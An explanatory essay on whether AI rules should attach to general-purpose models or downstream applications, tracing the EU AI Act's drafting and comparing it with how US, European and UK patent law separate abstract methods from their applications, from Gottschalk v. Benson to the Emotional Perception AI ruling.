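# Where AI regulation should attach: the general-purpose model or the downstream application

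## What does it mean to regulate the model or the application?

An AI model is a set of parameters, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, together with the architecture that runs them. An AI system joins one or more models to an interface, settings and other components so that people can use them. An application is an AI system that someone offers or uses for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, the chatbot was the system and GPT-3.5 was the model. GPT-3.5 was also a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it could do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Other companies could therefore build quite different applications on it.

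Lawmakers who want to control the risks of AI can write rules for models, regardless of how people later use them, or for applications, whichever model they run on. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does both, but its drafters settled on this only after changing their approach over three years.

### One model, three products

Suppose a small firm sells a triage assistant to hospital emergency departments. A nurse types in a new patient's age, complaint and vital signs. The firm's software adds instructions and the hospital's urgency scale, then sends the text to a general-purpose model on another company's servers. The model returns a suggested urgency level with a one-sentence explanation, and the nurse can accept or override the suggestion. The firm rents access to the model and has never held a copy of it.

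The same model also runs a recruitment tool that ranks CVs for a chain of shops, and a public chatbot that helps people with recipes, homework and anything else they ask about. All three products use identical parameters but differ in the instructions given to the model, the data it receives and the people who act on its output.

EU law still treats the products very differently. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive use or acts as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department among its worked examples of high-risk systems. The example covers only systems that do not perform clinical assessment or diagnosis, so we assume that the firm's assistant does neither. The recruitment tool is also high-risk. For the chatbot, the main requirement is to make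 clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

### Who sees what along the chain

The supply chain starts with the model provider, the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider chooses the architecture and training data and builds in the safety mechanisms. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis of how the Act divides duties, Teichmann (2026) argues that a provider can foresee generic dangers, such as people using a language model to write malware. It has no particular reason to foresee that its model will be used in an emergency room. Its control after release depends on how it supplies the model. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can update it for every customer overnight, but one that publishes the parameters for anyone to download gives up that control. Teichmann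 reads the Act's lighter treatment of openly released models as a consequence of this loss of control.

The next company may be a downstream modifier, which changes another company's model, for example by training it further on medical text. The triage firm could have rented its model from such a company. A modifier knows its own data and can test the altered model, but it depends on the model provider to disclose information about the original training.

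The triage firm is the system provider because it develops an AI system and puts its own name on it. The system runs on a model the firm rents from someone else, which it can replace with another but cannot inspect. The firm writes the instructions and designs the screen. It also sets the system's intended purpose, which is the use that a provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation.

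The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. It knows its patients and how its nurses behave on a busy night shift. It can require them to examine a patient before looking at the assistant's suggestion, and it can switch the assistant off. What it knows about the model's weaknesses comes from the firm. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, excludes private use from the definition of a deployer, so someone at home who asks the chatbot about chest pain is not one.

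The affected person, here the patient, may not know that software contributed to the wait, and cannot change it.

One company can fill several of these roles. The company behind the chatbot may well have trained the model itself, which would make it both the model provider and the system provider. The terms for these roles aren't settled either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study of four regulatory regimes, uses "deployer" for firms like the triage company and calls the hospital the "user".

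Reed and colleagues find that nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the risks, partly because companies keep what they know to themselves, usually for commercial confidentiality. Some companies do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when the model and the application are combined. Suppose the firm's form cuts off nurses' notes after 500 characters, and nurses tend to put current medication last. The model works as documented and the form works as designed, but the information that a patient takes blood thinners never reaches the model.

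Reed and colleagues conclude from this that a law placing every duty on one party makes that party answer for things it can neither know nor control. They would keep the regulated user, here the hospital, as the primary responsible party and add duties upstream, according to what each company contributes to the risk and can do to prevent it. Microsoft's funding is relevant because the company supplies AI upstream, though the proposal would add duties for such suppliers.

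### Object, actor and timing

People often use "regulating the model" to mean regulating the large AI companies, and sometimes to mean regulating AI before release. A statute has to specify separately which object triggers a duty, who must carry it out, and when.

A rule can apply to a model with certain capabilities or a system with a certain purpose. Choosing between them does not automatically settle who must comply. Because the triage assistant is classed as high-risk, the firm that sells it and the hospital that uses it have different duties. According to Teichmann, the hospital's include human oversight and keeping the system's logs for at least six months.

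An application can also trigger duties for providers near the top of the chain. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note on the draft Act, contained a rule for general-purpose systems that a deployer could use directly in even one high-risk scenario. Their providers would have had to list the high-risk uses in the instructions and make the system meet adapted requirements. Conversely, a model can trigger duties for the organization that deploys it. For example, a law could forbid public hospitals to use any model that has not passed a government evaluation.

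Duties can also take effect at different stages, whether during training, at release or in use. Much of the AI Act depends on "placing on the market", when someone first makes a model or system available in the EU, or "putting into service", when someone supplies a system for its first use. Free release counts as well as sale. Some duties start earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act's rules for model providers, date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land. This run is the first and longest phase of training. Once a model crosses a threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in its training), or the provider expects it to, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

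The timing of a duty limits what it can achieve. A check before training cannot cover the triage assistant, because nobody has thought of it yet. By the time the hospital switches the assistant on, training is long over and no one at the hospital can change the result.

### Before the harm and after it

Duties like these apply before anything has gone wrong. A regulator can fine the triage firm for missing documentation even if the assistant has never misjudged a patient's urgency. Liability, by contrast, begins with an injury. Suppose a patient arrives with back pain caused by a tearing aorta, the assistant suggests low urgency, the nurse agrees, and the patient dies in the waiting room. If the family sues, the court will decide who pays by asking what caused the death and, often, whether the defendant could have foreseen the danger and took reasonable precautions. A firm could lose that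 case despite having carried out every duty in advance, or ignore its duties for years without ever being sued.

The family's claim is weakest on foreseeability. Reed and colleagues point out that the law limits people's responsibility for their agents and machines, depending on which risks they could foresee and what they did about them. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who has suggested that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent. If that is right, the family could fail against every defendant, because the hospital had no warning, the firm could not look inside the model, and the model provider had never heard of the product. This is a fair argument for duties that apply before any harm occurs. They do not depend on a claimant finding the right defendant, and they produce records that may later be the family's best evidence.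 But they also burden firms whose products would never have hurt anyone, and they require legislators to guess beforehand where the danger lies.

The choice between regulating the model and regulating the application matters most for duties that apply before any harm occurs. Legislators writing such duties must specify what they are regulating before there is a particular harm to investigate, whereas a court hearing a case about a death can trace its causes back as far as the evidence allows.

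### How the question arose in EU law

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 was designed to regulate applications. Following EU product-safety law, the proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few practices, listed some systems as high-risk, and placed light duties or none on most of the rest. The provider of the finished high-risk system was responsible for compliance and had to secure by contract any information it needed from component suppliers.

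General-purpose AI did not fit this scheme. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that it is by definition not limited to a specific purpose that would put it in one of the risk categories. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, first responded by leaving it out. Its compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, added an article under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling or using one would trigger none of the Act's requirements. That was a strained reading, since a provider can intend a general use. In the triage case, it would have left the small firm with all of the provider's duties and the company that trained the model with none.

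A year later the Council had reversed its position. Its December 2022 text placed requirements close to the high-risk ones on providers of general-purpose systems, but exempted any provider that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before, on 30 November, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Gstrein and colleagues. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted duties for what it called foundation models, which would apply before anyone had built the model into a system.

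France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper of November 2023, quoted by TechInformed, insisting that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" and that the inherent risks lay in applications. *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023) reported that they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. In a Council of the European Union note of 28 November, the Council's presidency observed that the Council and the Parliament had targeted different parts of the chain out of what seemed to be the same concerns. It proposed a separate title for general-purpose models, with limited duties for all of them and more for those that posed systemic risks.

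The institutions reached a political deal in December, after a 36-hour negotiation, and the Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act grades systems by the risk of their use and, in a separate chapter, grades general-purpose models by their capabilities. Enforcement also depends on whether the rules apply to a system or a model. National authorities mainly enforce the rules for systems, while an AI Office inside the Commission enforces those for models.

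The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards for those systems had missed their deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So in December 2026 the company that trained the model behind the triage assistant already has duties under the chapter on models, while the firm selling the assistant to emergency departments has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

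Patent law has had a similar problem for much longer. Abstract methods, which could serve any number of uses, can't be patented, but technical applications of them can. Because applicants have a strong incentive to word their claims to qualify, the case law shows how well a distinction between the general and the applied holds up when good lawyers try to get around it.

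## How does patent law separate an abstract method from its application?

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for up to twenty years. A sentence in the patent, called the claim, defines what they may not do. An examiner first decides whether the invention is the kind of thing anyone can patent, a question known as patent eligibility, and then whether it is new and inventive. In the United States, abstract methods fail the eligibility test. In Europe, most of them pass it if the claim mentions a computer, but fail later, when the examiner asks whether the invention was obvious.

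### Why patent law excludes abstract methods

Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot of Bell Laboratories tried to patent a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to pure binary. Binary-coded decimal gives each decimal digit its own group of four bits, so 53 is 0101 0011. In pure binary, 53 is 110101. Their claims covered the conversion for any purpose.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting binary-coded decimal numbers into pure binary. The Court reasoned that the formula had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer, so a patent on using it there would in effect be a patent on the formula itself. Programmers who later needed the conversion to run trains or check driving licences would have had to get permission from the two inventors, even though the inventors had never considered those uses.

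Mathematical methods and scientific laws are basic tools for later work, and a patent on one would block uses that its inventor never foresaw. American lawyers call this pre-emption. In its more recent cases, the Supreme Court has made it the main reason for not allowing patents on such methods and laws.

Shahshahani (2025), in *Against the Abstract-Ideas Exclusion*, objects that the pre-emption argument covers only the costs of patenting abstract methods. A monopoly on a method does more harm if the method is useful for many later inventions, but society also gains more from encouraging someone to find it, which is the purpose of patents. The argument works only if there is a level of abstractness below which a patent's benefit to society exceeds its cost and above which the cost exceeds the benefit. Shahshahani calls this the single-crossing condition. The courts have explained why the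 cost rises with abstractness, but they have never shown that it overtakes the benefit, which rises for the same reason.

Bargaining is one reason costs might rise faster. Shahshahani imagines that Ahmad patents a compound for polishing wood and Bethany later patents a skin ointment made from it. Neither can sell the ointment without the other's consent, so both have a reason to make a deal. If a method of converting numbers had been patented, thousands of people would have been in Bethany's position, many of them unaware that they needed a licence, and some of the deals would have fallen through. The inventor needs only enough reward to make the work worthwhile, and beyond that point a wider patent blocks more people without producing more inventions.

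Shahshahani gives two answers to a version of this argument. The first is that we can't infer anything about a patent's returns to society from diminishing returns to its owner. That seems too quick, because society gains from a patent only if the reward leads to work that would otherwise have come later or never. The second answer, which is right, is that the argument applies to every kind of invention. A compound with thousands of uses raises the same difficulty as a formula with thousands of uses, so the argument supports limits on very broad patents, whether or not they are abstract.

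The evidence on whether patents block later innovation is mixed, and none of it compares abstract ideas with applied ones. Among the studies that Shahshahani cites, Galasso and Schankerman's *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015) found that citations to a patent rose substantially after a court invalidated it. The effect varied widely by field and was strong in computers and electronics. Sampat and Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) found that patents on human genes had little or no effect on later publications, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. If blocking depends mainly on the industry, the evidence would fit Shahshahani's proposal to replace the exclusion with closer scrutiny of troublesome fields such as software and business methods.

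Defenders of the exclusion also argue that basic science does not need patents, because curiosity and prestige already motivate the people who do it. Shahshahani calls this circular. Researchers who want to make money may avoid basic science because they can't patent the results.

Another defence of the exclusion, from Lemley, Risch, Sichelman and Wagner in *Life After Bilski* (2011), is that it stops inventors from claiming more than they have invented. Shahshahani points out that patent law already has other rules against this. In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court struck down a claim to lamp filaments of any carbonised fibrous or textile material because the inventors had made them only from carbonised paper, and it did not need to call the filaments abstract to do so.

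Shahshahani concludes only that the law has no good reason to treat abstract and applied ideas differently, which is a narrower claim than the article's title suggests. The law could treat them alike by allowing patents on both or on neither. In Shahshahani's view, many of the patents that courts reject as abstract should instead be rejected as obvious.

### How the US Supreme Court drew the line

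Unlike Benson and Tabbot, the next applicant, Dale Flook, named a field of use, the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons. During this process, operators watch temperatures and other readings, and an alarm sounds if one passes a limit. The right limit changes as the process runs. Flook's method measured the current value, used a formula to calculate an updated limit, and reset the alarm to it, but only the formula was new.

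Flook argued that his claim left everyone free to use the formula outside his industry. The Supreme Court still refused the patent, six to three, in *Parker v. Flook* (1978). The majority held that adding a conventional step after the calculation was not enough, because otherwise a skilled drafter could have patented Pythagoras's theorem by adding that surveyors might use the answer. The majority treated the formula as if it were already known, looked for invention in the rest of the claim, and found none.

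Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court reached the opposite result, holding by five votes to four that a process for moulding synthetic rubber was eligible for a patent. The rubber has to stay in a heated press for the right length of time. Manufacturers knew the Arrhenius equation, which relates curing time to temperature, but they could not reliably measure the temperature inside the press and had to estimate it. James Diehr and Theodore Lutton's process measured it continuously, used a computer to recalculate the time, and opened the press at the right moment. The Court said judges had to consider the claim as a whole, without first removing the equation. The majority also warned that Flook's method of analysis, taken to its extreme, would make every invention unpatentable, since all inventions rest on principles of nature.

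Diehr and Flook are hard to reconcile completely. Both methods take a measurement, put it through an equation and change a setting. The best distinction is that Diehr's process ended with properly cured rubber, while Flook's ended with a new alarm limit and did not change the chemical process. On that view, the result depends on how far the claim extends beyond the calculation to its physical effects, which lawyers can partly control when they draft it.

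For nearly three decades the Supreme Court left the matter to lower courts. By 2008 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, was asking whether a process used a particular machine or transformed something physical. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) the Supreme Court called this a useful clue but not the only test. The applicants had claimed a method of hedging risk in which an intermediary sells a commodity to consumers at a fixed price and makes offsetting trades with suppliers. The Court held that hedging was an abstract idea, and that limiting some of the claims to energy markets did not make them patentable.

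*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) concerned drugs for autoimmune diseases. Patients break these drugs down at different rates, so the right dose for one person can be too much or too little for another. The patents told doctors to give the drug, measure certain by-products in the blood, and treat levels outside a stated range as a sign that the dose might need changing. The Court considered the link between blood levels and proper dosage a law of nature. Doctors already gave the drug and took the measurements, so the other steps added nothing of substance. The Court said the patents would have tied up the natural law disproportionately and hindered further discoveries.

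In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Court applied the same reasoning to software. Alice's patents described a way to reduce the risk that one party to a trade pays and the other cannot. A computer acted as intermediary. It tracked each party's balance, allowed only the trades that both could afford, and then instructed their banks to settle. Using a trusted intermediary was an old commercial practice, and the Court found that the patents simply carried it out on an ordinary computer. The Court also rejected Alice's claims to the computer system itself, because otherwise an applicant could make any abstract idea eligible for a patent by describing the hardware.

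### The two-step test

Since *Alice*, US courts first ask whether a claim is "directed to" an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If so, they ask whether the claim's other elements, individually and in combination, add enough to make the claim a patent-eligible application of it.

Suppose the company behind the recruitment tool wants to patent this:

> A method comprising: receiving, at a server, the CVs of applicants for a job; using a trained machine-learning model to give each CV a suitability score; and displaying the applicants to a recruiter in order of score.

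At the first step, the claim is about ranking job applicants, which recruiters have always done on paper. The Federal Circuit has repeatedly held that collecting information, analysing it and displaying the result is an abstract idea. At the second step, the claim fails because it adds only a server, a trained model and a screen, all performing their ordinary functions. Limiting the claim to jobs in shops would narrow the monopoly but would not make the claim eligible, as *Flook* and *Bilski* show.

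The company would have a stronger case if it had improved the computer itself. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a new way of organising a database because they concerned how the computer worked rather than just a task it performed. Such claims can pass at the first step.

A court can apply the whole test before the parties have exchanged any evidence. Shahshahani regards this as the test's main practical value because it gets rid of bad patents cheaply. It also means that a judge may decide a technique is conventional without hearing from anyone who uses it.

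### Machine learning: Recentive and Desjardins

Recentive Analytics held four patents on uses of machine learning in entertainment and broadcasting. In two of them, a model learned from data such as past ticket sales, proposed a schedule for live events, and revised it as new data arrived. The other two covered network maps, which set out the programmes a broadcaster shows on each station in different parts of the country. Recentive sued Fox, and the trial court dismissed the case at the outset.

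In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit ruled for the first time on whether someone can patent the use of established machine-learning methods on a new kind of data. It upheld the dismissal of Recentive's suit. Recentive accepted that it had not invented machine learning, but relied on the repeated training of its models and the way they updated schedules and network maps. The court answered that repeated training is part of machine learning. People had long drawn up such schedules and maps by hand, and neither doing it faster with a computer nor being the first to use machine learning in the field made the method eligible for a patent. The court left room for patents on improvements to the models themselves.

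The main criticism of the ruling is that the court confused eligibility with obviousness. Getting a known technique to work in a new field can take ingenuity. Someone has to find the right data, decide what the model should predict, and work out why early attempts failed. Whether Recentive had done any of this is a question of fact, and the case ended before anyone could present evidence on it. Shahshahani's general complaint that courts use abstractness to dispose of patents whose real fault is obviousness fits the case well. In the court's favour, the patents did not describe any such difficulty or how to overcome it. If a patent's only instruction is to train a suitable model, readers must do most of the work themselves.

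Later in 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office reached the opposite result on a different kind of invention in *Ex parte Desjardins*, which concerned an application from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another tends to lose its ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how much each parameter matters to the first task and, during training on the second, discourages large changes to the important ones. One network can then learn several tasks in turn, which takes less storage than keeping a separate network for each.

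The office's appeal board had rejected the claims as an abstract mathematical calculation. In September a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, reversed that part of the decision. Relying on *Enfish*, the panel held that the claims improved how the model itself worked. It warned that examiners who described such inventions too generally would exclude AI from patents altogether, and said that the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure were the proper tools for limiting patents. It left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, so DeepMind did not get its patent at that point. In November the office made the ruling binding on its examiners, but it does not bind courts.

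The two decisions are compatible, but together they show that a method's generality doesn't determine whether it is abstract. Recentive's patents failed even though they covered particular tasks in a particular industry. DeepMind's method, which would work for a network trained on almost anything, passed. Eligibility under US law now seems to depend on whether the inventor has improved the technology, which is a poor guide to where the invention sits in the supply chain. This complicates using the distinction in AI regulation.

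### Europe's low entry test and strict filter

The European Patent Convention is a treaty separate from EU law, and the UK is still a member. Article 52 allows patents for inventions "in all fields of technology" that are new, inventive and capable of industrial use. It then lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, business methods and computer programs. The article's last paragraph limits the exclusion to these things "as such".

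Most of the argument has been about the words "as such". The European Patent Office (EPO) reads the exclusion narrowly. A computer program on its own is excluded, but a method that uses a computer involves something technical and so is not a program "as such". This is the "any hardware" test, and almost any applicant can pass it. According to the UK Supreme Court judgment *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (Briggs and Leggatt, 2026), which sets out the European case law, even a pencil and paper would satisfy it.

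On its own, this test would make the exclusions worthless. The English Court of Appeal objected that it would allow a new piece of music as long as someone claimed it on a CD. The EPO addresses this by applying the exclusions again when it assesses inventive step. Under its 2002 *COMVIK* decision, only features that contribute to the invention's technical character can support an inventive step.

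The patent in *COMVIK* described a SIM card with two identities, so that a mobile phone user could switch between them and have work and private calls billed separately. Dividing the bill is a commercial aim, so the EPO's Board of Appeal made it part of the problem to be solved. The Board then asked whether the solution would have been obvious to an engineer who had been told to let one phone charge two accounts. The applicant therefore got no credit for the commercial idea.

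The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest body, explained in decision G 1/19 (2021) that a mathematical or commercial feature that is not technical on its own can still count if it helps to solve a technical problem. The equation in Diehr's process would qualify because it determines when the press opens. A technical feature may also contribute nothing, as would have been the case if Diehr had specified the screws in the computer's casing, which have no bearing on how the rubber cures.

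G 1/19 concerned Bentley Systems' patent application for a computer simulation of how a crowd moves through a building, which architects could use to test a design before construction. The Enlarged Board held that a simulation claimed on its own can count as solving a technical problem, but it must have a technical effect beyond the ordinary running of a program on a computer. Basing the simulation on technical principles does not guarantee such an effect, and claiming it as part of a design process makes no difference. One way to meet the test is to produce results specifically meant for controlling a machine. Results that only inform a human decision are harder to defend.

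The claim to a CV-ranking method would pass the European entry test because it mentions a server. The examiner would then ask what each feature contributes. Choosing which applicants a recruiter should see first is an administrative aim, and scoring them serves that aim. The rest of the claim, a server that runs a model and sends results to a screen, is obvious. The claim therefore fails in Europe as it does in the United States, but on a different ground and after a search for earlier inventions.

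Flook lost in much the same way. The US Supreme Court majority treated his formula as known and looked for invention elsewhere in the claim, as an EPO examiner does with a non-technical feature. The EPO does this when assessing inventiveness, while US courts do it when assessing eligibility. In *Duns*, a 2006 decision that G 1/19 endorsed, the Board of Appeal kept the two questions separate, holding that whether something is an invention does not depend on whether it adds anything to what was already known. By that standard, the second step of *Alice* belongs under inventiveness, since a court can hardly decide that a feature is conventional without considering what came before it.

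### The UK changes sides

For almost twenty years the UK had its own test, set by the Court of Appeal in *Aerotel v Telco* (2006). Examiners had to work out what the claim meant, identify what the inventor had added to human knowledge, ask whether that contribution consisted only of excluded matter, and check that it was technical. The court thought the "any hardware" approach plainly wrong, and called the EPO's practice of treating excluded matter as already known "not intellectually honest".

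The case that ended *Aerotel* was about recommending music. Emotional Perception AI wanted to find tracks that would affect a listener in a similar way, using only properties that a machine can measure. Its method measures the distance between pairs of tracks in two ways. One distance comes from people's written descriptions, such as "happy and exciting" or "sad and relaxing", which a language-processing system turns into numbers. The other comes from measurable properties such as tempo and rhythm. The company then trains a neural network to place the tracks so that the distances based on measured properties come closer to those based on descriptions. After training, the network can analyse a track that nobody has described, and the system recommends the tracks nearest to it.

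The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the patent application because it considered the invention a computer program. The High Court disagreed in 2023, holding that a neural network isn't a program because no human has written the instructions it follows. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2024. On 11 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal but rejected its main argument.

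That argument began with neural networks built directly into electronic circuits. Such a device has no central processor reading a list of commands, so the company said that it had no program. The company then argued that a network running on an ordinary computer merely imitates the device, and therefore has no program either. Two professional bodies that intervened in the case argued instead that a network is a mathematical function and its weights are data the function uses.

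Briggs and Leggatt held that a neural network is an abstract model that can be implemented on many kinds of hardware. Whatever the hardware, the network is a set of instructions for manipulating data to produce a desired result, and therefore a program for a computer. The instructions include the weights and biases, the arrangement of the neurons, and the mathematical function that each neuron applies. The network is still a program when training produces some of these instructions, because programmers have long used programs to write other programs. It is also still a program if a manufacturer fixes the weights permanently in a chip. The Court of Appeal had identified the program with the weights alone. The Supreme Court's wider definition, which covers both parameters and architecture, corresponds closely to what AI lawyers call a model.

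If a neural network is a program, the judges then had to decide whether the company had claimed a program "as such". On this question they abandoned *Aerotel*. UK courts are not bound by the EPO, but they normally follow settled decisions of its Enlarged Board unless convinced that these are wrong, so that the same treaty means the same thing everywhere. The judges also saw merit in the EPO's criticism of *Aerotel*. The question under Article 52 is whether there is an invention, but the *Aerotel* test required courts to identify what the inventor had contributed, which brings in novelty and inventiveness too early.

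The head of the UK office, the Comptroller General, had argued that the "any hardware" test was merely cosmetic, since any competent drafter could satisfy it by mentioning a piece of equipment. Briggs and Leggatt agreed that the test was very easy to pass but thought the words "as such" justified it. The company's claims passed because they mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. The Comptroller General also pointed out that nobody had identified a case in which the change of test would alter the outcome. The judges thought this irrelevant, because an office has to apply the law correctly whether or not the results differ.

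The UK Supreme Court did not decide whether Emotional Perception AI should get its patent. That depended on what the judges called the intermediate step, the filtering that comes between the entry test and the question of inventiveness. The court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) noted that no one in the UK had ever carried out this step, and the judges had heard little argument about it. They sent the application back to the patent office.

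### What remains different in the UK

The UK has adopted the EPO's reading of Article 52 but not all of its working methods. An EPO examiner assesses inventiveness by identifying a technical problem and asking whether the solution was obvious. UK examiners still use a method named after the 2007 case *Pozzoli v BDMO*. They identify the skilled person and what that person would know, work out the inventive concept, compare it with what already existed, and ask whether the differences were obvious. The Supreme Court therefore left out the last of the seven principles in *Duns*, on how to formulate the technical problem.

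In July the UK office issued a practice notice, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), on how its examiners should apply the judgment. They may raise an eligibility objection only if a claim involves no technical means. They must then check whether each feature of the claim contributes to the technical character of the whole. The EPO's examination guidelines may help them but do not bind them. The notice describes a contribution as helping to solve a technical problem, so in practice the UK filter may end up very close to the European one.

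Shortly after the judgment, Wolters Kluwer's *UK Supreme Court changes the approach to patentability of Computer Implemented Inventions* (2026) said it was not yet clear whether the overall bar for patentability had gone up or down. The first results suggest that the answer depends heavily on who does the filtering.

An examiner reported on the returned application on 28 May. GJE's *Emotional Perception* (2026), an account by a firm of patent attorneys, describes the reasoning. The examiner found that running a neural network on a computer produced no technical effect beyond the normal working of the machine. Recommending files that a person would find more useful was not a technical aim, and neither was matching measurable properties to human perceptions. After removing everything connected with these, the examiner was left with a processor that could train and run neural networks, a database,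 a communications network and a user's device. Earlier systems already had all of these, so the examiner found no inventive step. By then the examiner had excluded the training method, which the courts had called the "trick" of the invention.

This result can be reconciled with *Desjardins*, where the US office gave a training method credit as technology. DeepMind's method changed how well a network could learn, whatever the task, whereas Emotional Perception used a familiar training technique to produce better recommendations. But much of the outcome depends on how the examiner describes the invention. A sympathetic examiner could have described Emotional Perception's as a more efficient way of searching a database, which sounds much more technical.

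UK officials do not always make the same choice. In August, Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) reported on another application, in which the hearing officer rejected most of the examiner's analysis and handled the intermediate step very differently. But in October, World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026) reported that the office had turned Emotional Perception down again, eight months after the company won in the Supreme Court.

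## What can AI rules take from patent law, and where does the comparison fail?

Most writing on patents and AI is about whether inventors can patent AI. Just Security's *Changing the Story*, for example, argues that inventors invite rejection by describing AI as an imitation of human thought, because US law tends to treat steps a person could perform with pencil and paper as abstract. No published work appears to use patent law at length as a guide to where AI rules should attach. The nearest is *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), which applies copyright law to the generative-AI supply chain and warns against treating any single analogy as definitive, since the same model can resemble a search engine, a library and an author.

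The comparison with patents has to be argued from the cases, and it works better for some features of the problem than for others. Patent officials and AI regulators both have to decide when something general has become something particular, and both deal with companies that can choose their wording and structure their business to influence that decision.

### A new label on the same model

Dale Flook could not patent his formula for alarm limits by confining it to one industrial process. The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to machine learning when it rejected Recentive's patents on scheduling events. Mintz's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) quotes the court's objection that the patents merely applied "generic machine learning to new data environments".

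Suppose the company that trained the model behind the triage assistant sells a second copy under a medical name, licensed only for hospital use. The parameters are identical, so anyone who ignores the licence can still use the copy to rank CVs or write malware. A rule about what a model can do should treat both copies alike. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), does so by applying "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

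The field of use still matters, even in patent law, because an inventor can patent a new use of an old drug. Amarin first won approval to sell its drug Vascepa for very high levels of certain fats in the blood, and later obtained two patents on using it to reduce the risk of heart disease (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs*, 2026). The drug had not changed, but it now helped different patients. Similarly, the triage assistant and the recipe chatbot share their parameters but can hurt people in different ways. Regulators therefore have good reason to add duties for a product that is actually used in medicine, though they shouldn't excuse a model from duties about its general abilities just because it has a medical label.

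### Words that cost nothing

Alice's lawyers claimed its settlement scheme as a method, a computer system that carried out the method, and a storage medium containing the program. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alice Corp. Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), seven of ten Federal Circuit judges rejected the method and the medium, but the court divided equally on the system, although the underlying scheme was the same. The Supreme Court rejected all three and, according to Knobbe Martens' *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, repeated an earlier warning against making patent eligibility "depend simply on the draftsman's art".

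Lawyers still draft with the test in mind. Advice for patent practitioners on Mondaq calls concrete detail "increasingly an eligibility strategy". It suggests that an applicant pushed by a US examiner to explain how an invention improves the computer should use the same explanation in Europe. Some of this is healthy, because a more detailed claim usually covers less, so the applicant gives up some coverage to get the patent. But an applicant who adds a server to the claim gives up no coverage if nobody would run the method without one.

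Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes about it. The recruitment tool's provider might call it a way to organise applications, remove the word "ranking" from the brochure and ship the same software. Whether this would work depends on the statute and on who enforces it. Lawmakers can judge such a test in advance by working out what a firm gives up by using the words that exempt it. A model provider loses hospital customers if it blocks their accounts, but loses nothing if it writes "not for clinical use" on page 30 of its terms and keeps selling to them. The Council's 2022 text exempted providers that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith, so its effect would have depended heavily on how regulators established good faith.

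### A low entry test with a finer one behind it

Briggs and Leggatt replaced the *Aerotel* test with a "very low hurdle" followed by a filter. Since then, the first stage has been easy to decide in the UK. The filter is now the difficult part, and officials at the same patent office have applied it in different ways. The UK's experience suggests that a two-stage test reduces argument about what passes the first stage but doesn't make the final result more predictable.

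A single threshold test, such as patent eligibility, has not been very predictable either. In 2019 the US patent office gave its examiners new guidance on eligibility, although neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had changed the test. According to Rapacke Law Group's *Patent Eligibility for AI Inventions*, the office's economists found that in the technologies *Alice* had affected, examiners then became 25% less likely to reject a claim as ineligible in their first decision, and uncertainty in these decisions fell by 44%.

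Shahshahani adds that the US test works poorly as a quick way to dispose of obvious patents, because it removes some abstract ideas that were not obvious and misses obvious inventions that are not abstract. A quick test is reasonably safe for choosing what to examine more closely, but much riskier as the final decision on who escapes regulation.

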